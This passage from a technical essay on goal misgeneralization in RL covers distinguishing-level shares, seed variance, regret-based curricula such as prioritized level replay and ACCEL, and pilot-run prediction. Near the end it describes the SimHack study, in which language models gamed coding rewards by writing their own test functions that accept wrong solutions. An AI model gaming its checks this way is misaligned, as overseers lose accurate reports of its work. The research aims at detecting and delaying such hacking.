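- **Cheese elsewhere first:** cheese reaches $T$. In a second stage with the cheese in the corner, the sum is already at its target, so the corner stays at 0.

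Both agents have seen the same levels, but only the first still values the corner. This is an extrapolation, because the goals in Brown and Young's experiments differed in color and shape, not location. Their stages were also entirely separate, whereas rare distinguishing levels are normally mixed in with the others.

Order may matter less on average than this example implies. Brown and Young tested how well different versions of their model predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often. Excluding near-ties, the full model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage. So earlier training clearly matters, but knowing the exact order adds little to the predictions for most pairs of goals. Each agent came from a single training run, so chance could account for some of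 the differences between agents.

Chance can strongly affect which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of Langosco's maze with colored lines and gems. In their first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line while others chose the gem.

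This is because yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, which the network receives as separate channels. An agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and the seed seems to determine which one it uses. In a new set of 100 agents with plain black backgrounds, about as many preferred a red line as a green one, and many had no strong preference. Only one of the 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

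Nothing in these agents' training favored one preference over another, so the experiments correspond to $\alpha = 0$. Contradicting levels should reduce the seed's influence, but nobody has measured how much remains near a threshold. The grid-world sweeps can't settle this because their main graphs show averages, which hide a difference that matters to a designer who trains only one agent. An average return halfway between failure and success could mean that every agent sometimes fetches the cheese, or that half the agents always do and the rest never do.

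Experiments with few seeds can also miss rare results. If 10% of training runs at some share end with the wrong goal, eight runs have a 43% chance of including none of them ($0.9^8$), and three runs have a 73% chance. A team would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-512 outcome.

### A sweep that would settle the matter

An experiment that varied $\alpha$, the length of training, $p$ and the order of levels together could test these explanations against one another. The corner maze would be a good place to start because the mouse always passes the fork. Researchers could use shares of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and run each for 20 million, 200 million and 2,000 million steps. Three of these nine combinations contain the same number of contradicting levels:

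| Share (α) | Training steps | Contradicting levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | about 15,600 |
| 1% | 200 million | about 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 million | about 15,600 |

If the count decides the goal, the three groups should end up alike. If the share decides it, the 10% group should do best despite its short training. The researchers would have to check that this group can navigate at all after 20 million steps, since otherwise an inability to navigate could be mistaken for a wrong goal.

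As in the earlier proposal for comparing labels with rewards, a short supervised phase could set the initial success rate $p$ to 1% in half of the agents and 10% in the rest. If the number of successes is what matters, agents with $p = 10\%$ and a 1% share of contradicting levels should do about as well after the same length of training as agents with $p = 1\%$ and a 10% share, even though the second group gets ten times as many contradicting levels.

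To test whether order matters, researchers could place the same contradicting levels in the first tenth of training, in the last tenth, or evenly throughout. Brown and Young's model predicts that early levels work best. Suau's experiments with the Frozen T-Maze suggest the opposite, because those agents later lost what they had learned in early episodes. Late levels have a different disadvantage, because by then the mouse may almost never turn away from the corner. To separate these effects, researchers would need to record $p$ both at the start of training and when the contradicting levels arrive.

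With 20 seeds for each of the 54 combinations, the sweep would take 1,080 training runs. Abdel Sadek's team needed about 40 minutes on one graphics processor to run 200 million steps in the corner maze. At that speed, the sweep would take about 2,700 processor hours, compared with the roughly 3,900 the team reports for all its experiments. The results should include the proportion of seeds that end with each goal as well as the average return. Repeating a smaller version in the dish maze, with one grid for the dish and then with six, would test whether a rule that fits the corner maze also predicts where the threshold lies when the proxy goal is easier to see.

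## Choosing training environments with or without a target share

Until someone runs such a sweep, a designer still has to choose training levels. They can fix the share of distinguishing levels in advance or use a training method that searches for levels where the agent falls short.

### Reusing a measured share

A share that worked in one training run is good evidence about another run only if both use the same level generator, algorithm, training budget and starting policy. Each of these affected learning in earlier results. The share needed was about 10% in the corner maze but 1% in the dish maze, where longer training lowered it further. Given the same rewards on ImageNet, MaxRL learned but REINFORCE learned almost nothing. In the film-quotation experiments, whether a model learned the quotation depended on its starting success rate.

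A team can therefore keep its target share when it retrains the same agent with new random seeds, as long as the share includes some margin for failures that a handful of seeds would miss. It should measure again if it enlarges the maze or starts from a different pretrained model.

### What to record besides the share

Four other quantities help to explain why a given share works or fails:

- the encounter rate, logged throughout training because it can fall as the agent improves
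- the success rate $p$ at the fork, both at the start and later
- the reward spread over repeated attempts at the same level
- the number of disambiguating episodes in which the agent earned the reward for the true goal.

Measuring the reward spread requires repeated attempts at each level, because an average over levels can mislead. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), on choosing training questions for language models, points out that a predicted success rate near one half may describe a mixture of very easy and very hard questions. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives that, with GRPO, the average size of the advantage on a question is exactly twice the reward spread.

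The corner maze, with 256 levels per update and about 6,100 updates per run, can serve as a worked example. At a nominal share of 10%, solvable distinguishing levels make up 9.3% of training, which is the effective share. The mouse always passes the fork. Suppose that it picks the cheese branch 2% of the time, counting one episode per level. The expected number of rewarded disambiguating episodes per update is then

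$$256 \times 0.093 \times 1 \times 0.02 \approx 0.48.$$

The table compares this design with two variants. In one, the fork lies on a detour that the mouse takes 20% of the time. In the other, the designer first raises $p$ to 10% with a short supervised phase, then cuts the share to a fifth. The success rates and the detour rate are assumptions, held constant throughout training to compute the totals.

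| Design | Effective share | Encounter rate | Success rate at the fork | Reward spread in a distinguishing level | Rewarded episodes in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 9.3% | 9.3% | 2% | 0.14 | about 2,900 |
| Fork on a detour | 9.3% | 1.9% | 2% | 0.06 | about 580 |
| Smaller share, higher $p$ | 1.9% | 1.9% | 10% | 0.30 | about 2,900 |

The first two designs have the same share, but one yields five times as many rewarded episodes as the other. The last two have the same encounter rate but also differ by a factor of five. The spread column assumes that every distinguishing level is equally hard.

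These measurements can also help in choosing what to change. In the detour maze, doubling the share would raise the count from 580 to about 1,160, while starting episodes at the fork would raise it to 2,900. If the count is already high and the agent still pursues the corner, the problem may be credit assignment, and rewarding the single decision at the fork might help more than adding levels.

### Minimax expected regret

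To log visits to the fork, a designer has to know where it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this requirement by changing what training optimizes. The regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the best possible true return minus the agent's own:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Instead of the highest average return, minimax expected regret asks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the mix $\Lambda$ that is worst for it:

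$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda).$$

The paper's second theorem is that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its true return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, for any mix of levels in the space that the adversary can search. An agent that sees the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under the worst mix, and so under any deployment mix.

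The share $\alpha$ does not appear in this result. Under average return, a mouse that always ran to the corner stayed within a 2% tolerance at $\alpha = 1\%$. Under minimax regret, the adversary can choose to present only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, which brings the mouse's regret close to 1, about 50 times the tolerance.

If the adversary's mix falls short of the worst case by $\eta$, the theorem's bound weakens to $\varepsilon + \eta$. An adversary that never finds a level with the cheese elsewhere could fall short by almost 1, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

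Hidden information also weakens the guarantee. If some mazes look identical but have the cheese in different places, no agent can avoid all regret in them. Once an agent's regret in the other mazes is below that unavoidable amount, the objective does not reward further improvement there.

### Prioritized level replay and ACCEL

No practical method solves this optimization exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of levels, 4,096 in their experiments, and alternates at random between two kinds of cycle:

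1. In about two cycles out of three, it draws new levels from the designer's mix, runs the current agent in them and estimates its regret. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the buffer. The agent does not train on these episodes.
2. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the buffer, favoring those with high estimated regret. The agent trains on them with PPO, and the algorithm updates their estimates.

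ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a step after each training cycle. It makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on, runs the agent in them and may add them to the buffer. In the main experiments, each copy had 12 random edits. In the corner maze, an edit added or removed a wall or moved the mouse's starting point, but never moved the cheese.

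Regret depends on the best possible return, which training algorithms usually don't know. As *TRACED* (2025) explains, existing methods therefore replace it with something they can measure. The practical estimate in these experiments, max-latest, subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level:

$$\hat G_{\text{max-latest}} = \hat V_{\max}(\theta) - \hat V_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta).$$

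For comparison, the team also used an oracle that calculated the best return exactly. In the corner maze, the best return is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the oracle compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each level.

### How rare the levels could be

Both methods raised the share of distinguishing levels in training above their share in the designer's mix, except with max-latest estimates in Keys and Chests. The paper plots the raised shares but doesn't give the numbers. In the corner maze, agents trained on a fixed mix needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the true goal. With either estimate, both methods succeeded when the designer's mix contained 1%, and some combinations succeeded with less. With ACCEL and the oracle, agents learned the true goal in all three grid worlds at every positive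 share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

By a rough count, ACCEL had few distinguishing levels to start from. In the corner maze, it samples about 1.6 million new levels per run, and at the smallest share only about 16 of them would have the cheese outside the corner. Editing can turn one of these into thousands of similar levels. Prioritized level replay samples twice as often and would find about 31, but it cannot make more of them, and 31 levels would fill less than 1% of its buffer.

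The regret-based methods were also less sensitive to how easily the agent could see the proxy. In the dish maze, adding dish grids hurt agents trained on a fixed mix but made little difference to those trained with regret-based methods. This helps designers who can't tell in advance how easy the proxy goal will be to learn.

These methods take more computing time because they also run the agent in levels it does not train on. A training run in the corner maze took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for a fixed mix. Maps of the agents' performance by cheese position also show blind spots where an otherwise successful agent still failed to fetch the cheese.

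### Knowing what return was possible

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with max-latest estimates did worse than training on a fixed mix. The agent seldom earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate understated the return achievable there.

Suppose the best return in such a level is 2.8, but an agent that spends its time collecting keys earns 1.0 every time. Its true regret is 1.8, but its estimated regret is zero. In an ordinary level where the agent averages 2.2 and once earned 2.7, the estimate is 0.5, so the adversary favors the ordinary level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that this bias hurt ACCEL even more than it hurt prioritized level replay, and suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility became a disadvantage.

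Classification doesn't have this difficulty, because checking a prediction against its label reveals a failure at once. Just Train Twice, a supervised method from 2021, trains a classifier, collects the training examples it gets wrong and gives them more weight when training a second classifier. This step doesn't require anyone to identify the minority groups.

The closest equivalent for an agent would be to give more weight to levels with low returns, which Abdel Sadek's team also tried. The adversary filled about 80% of its buffer with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese, although only about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels were unsolvable. The agents failed even in ordinary levels. Using regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable level is also zero, so the regret is zero. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) lists this as an advantage of regret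 over drawing levels at random.

The one-choice example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a solvable level pays 1 for the right branch and 0 for the other, and the agent tries it eight times. A max-latest style of estimate is then, on average,

$$1-(1-p)^8-p.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Loss on a labeled example, $-\ln p$ | True regret, $1-p$ | Average estimated regret, 8 attempts | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
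| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When the agent almost never succeeds, the loss and the true regret are highest, but the estimated regret is close to zero. An adversary that relies on such estimates may therefore fail to select the levels where the agent pursues the proxy goal most consistently. Recording the best return for each level from earlier in training helps, but only if the agent has succeeded in that level before.

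The last column is learnability, the square of the reward spread. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. It cites a 2024 study in which Rutherford and colleagues found that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability. Training on the most learnable levels often worked better than training on levels chosen by either estimate. But learnability falls towards zero even faster than estimated regret does as successes become rare.

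*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the same two estimates. Positive value loss averages the positive part of the agent's advantages, so it favors levels where the agent does better than expected, even though agents usually do worse than expected on hard levels. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's predictions from the highest return so far, so it requires at least one good attempt. The paper's alternative, maximised negative advantage, identifies moments when the critic predicted a high return and the agent then did worse.

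They tested the new estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes has to fetch a key to unlock a door. Mazes that require the key are a small share of random levels, much like distinguishing levels in a training mix. Prioritized level replay did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates, but with the new one it was the best of the existing methods. Sampling by learnability also did poorly. This is encouraging for goal learning, though these agents were failing at a hard skill, not pursuing a proxy goal.

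The new estimate might even make use of a misled critic. In the earlier CoinRun illustration, the critic's prediction rose to 9 near the end wall, and the episode then ended without a reward. That drop of 9 would mark the level as high-regret, although the critic had learned nothing about coins. This inference is limited by a rule that Mead and colleagues added because the critic can overestimate what is possible in unsolvable levels: they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. A CoinRun agent would often pass this test because it collects many coins by accident, but a mouse that never leaves its route to the corner would not.

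Another remedy is to train a second agent and use its return as the estimate of the best possible return. That would work if the second agent sometimes fetched the cheese, but if it had the same biases and also ran to the corner, both agents would earn nothing and the estimated regret would again be zero.

### Levels that never arise

Prioritized level replay can't help when $\alpha$ is zero, because there are no distinguishing levels to replay. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments, since its edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Abdel Sadek's team therefore tried other kinds of edits. When the last edit placed the cheese at random with probability $\alpha$ and in the corner otherwise, ACCEL did worse than with edits that didn't move the cheese, because most copies of a useful level lost what made it useful. When the last edit always placed the cheese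 at random, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at $\alpha = 0$.

That success is less surprising given that the designer had already decided the cheese could move, and edits that can move it anywhere produce distinguishing levels. Still, a designer who lets edits change everything the simulator can represent does not have to guess which change will matter.

Editing levels also helped in language model training. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles from generators with adjustable settings. Each combination of settings is a level. They estimated regret on a problem as 1 minus the success rate if any attempt succeeded, and as 0 otherwise. On a task about dice probabilities, choosing by regret from a fixed set of levels gave 31.2% accuracy after 500 steps. Adding edited levels raised accuracy to 62.5%, and adding random new levels as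 well raised it to 71.8%. Edited levels without regret-based selection gave only 47.1%, so editing and regret-based selection worked better together than either did alone. None of these tasks had a proxy goal, and, as before, problems that the model never solved counted as having no regret.

### Wrong rewards and missing situations

Both approaches require a correct reward in the rare levels, but an error there may do more damage under regret-based selection. Suppose a bug in one unusual maze once gave the mouse a reward of 5 instead of 1. Max-latest would keep using that return as the maze's highest, so the maze's estimated regret would stay high until the mouse learned to trigger the bug reliably. ACCEL would also make copies of the maze. With a fixed mix, the maze would appear only as often as the designer's generator produced it. A designer who uses regret should therefore inspect the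 levels that collect in the buffer, which may also reveal an unsuspected proxy goal.

Both approaches also need a space of levels that contains the relevant situations. The theorem covers any deployment mix within that space, but nothing outside it. Neither approach could prepare the scheduling assistant for a pandemic that its simulator cannot represent. Simulators that learn to generate environments could widen the space. Mead and colleagues suggest using a regret estimate to guide such a simulator, but have not built this.

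A fixed share is simpler and easier to check when the designer knows the proxy goal and can reproduce a situation where it and the intended goal call for different behavior. Regret-based selection makes more sense when the proxy goal is unknown but the simulator can vary many features and the agent succeeds at least occasionally. A designer can also combine the two methods, since a larger share of such situations in the underlying mix gives the adversary more of them to find.

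### Pilot runs instead of a universal threshold

A designer does not need a threshold that holds everywhere, only a prediction for the run being planned. Small pilot runs might provide one.

For goals, Brown and Young have come closest to predicting a threshold. Their model of how training gives objects their value uses one set of 57 parameters for 298 agents. They fitted it to agents trained on a single goal, and it then successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. A pilot study needs the same kind of prediction, from runs that take little compute to a more complicated one. But they did not vary the share of levels that separate two goals, so the model has not been used to predict a threshold.

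A more direct attempt, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed. It trained language models on programming problems whose prompts mentioned a test function without showing it. A model could earn full reward by writing its own test function that accepted a wrong solution. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

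SimHack predicts the onset without running the planned training. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws simulated answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all prompts according to which answers earned reward. The strengths of these updates come from a few completed runs. The starting probabilities come from sampling the target model before training, which takes little compute and measures something like $p$.

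The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in the order of the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. For one recipe the error was zero, probably because hacking never reached the halfway mark before training ended. Without that recipe, the average error was 12.9%.

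Five real runs of the target recipe predicted the median onset of five others with an average error of 23.5%, about twice as large. The onset therefore varied considerably by chance between runs of the same recipe. An $\alpha$ threshold measured with three or eight seeds may therefore be imprecise.

The initial hacking rate alone did not determine when hacking began, just as production rate alone was a poor predictor in the experiments by Lyu's team. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four prompt orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orders than under four standard ones. The ten small runs took about 133 processor hours in total, which is less time than three runs of the larger model take at about 49 hours each.

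Nobody has tested SimHack on goal misgeneralization, and it would need changes first. It relies on a detector that labels each training answer as a hack or not. When the cheese is in the corner, no detector can identify the mouse's goal, so the pilot runs would need regular tests on levels that distinguish the goals and that the agent does not train on. SimHack also learns separate parameters for each prompt and assumes that the planned run uses the same prompts. A maze generator keeps producing new levels, so a simulator would have to group them, perhaps by the cheese's distance from the corner. The eight recipes did not vary the share of prompts with a loophole, which would be the nearest equivalent of $\alpha$.

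The grid worlds would be a good place to try this, because full runs take little enough compute that researchers could check every prediction. They could fit a simulator to short runs at shares of 3% and 30%, then use it to predict what proportion of seeds would learn to fetch the cheese in full runs at 1% and 10%. The simulator would be worth using only if it predicted this better than a few full runs at the same share would.
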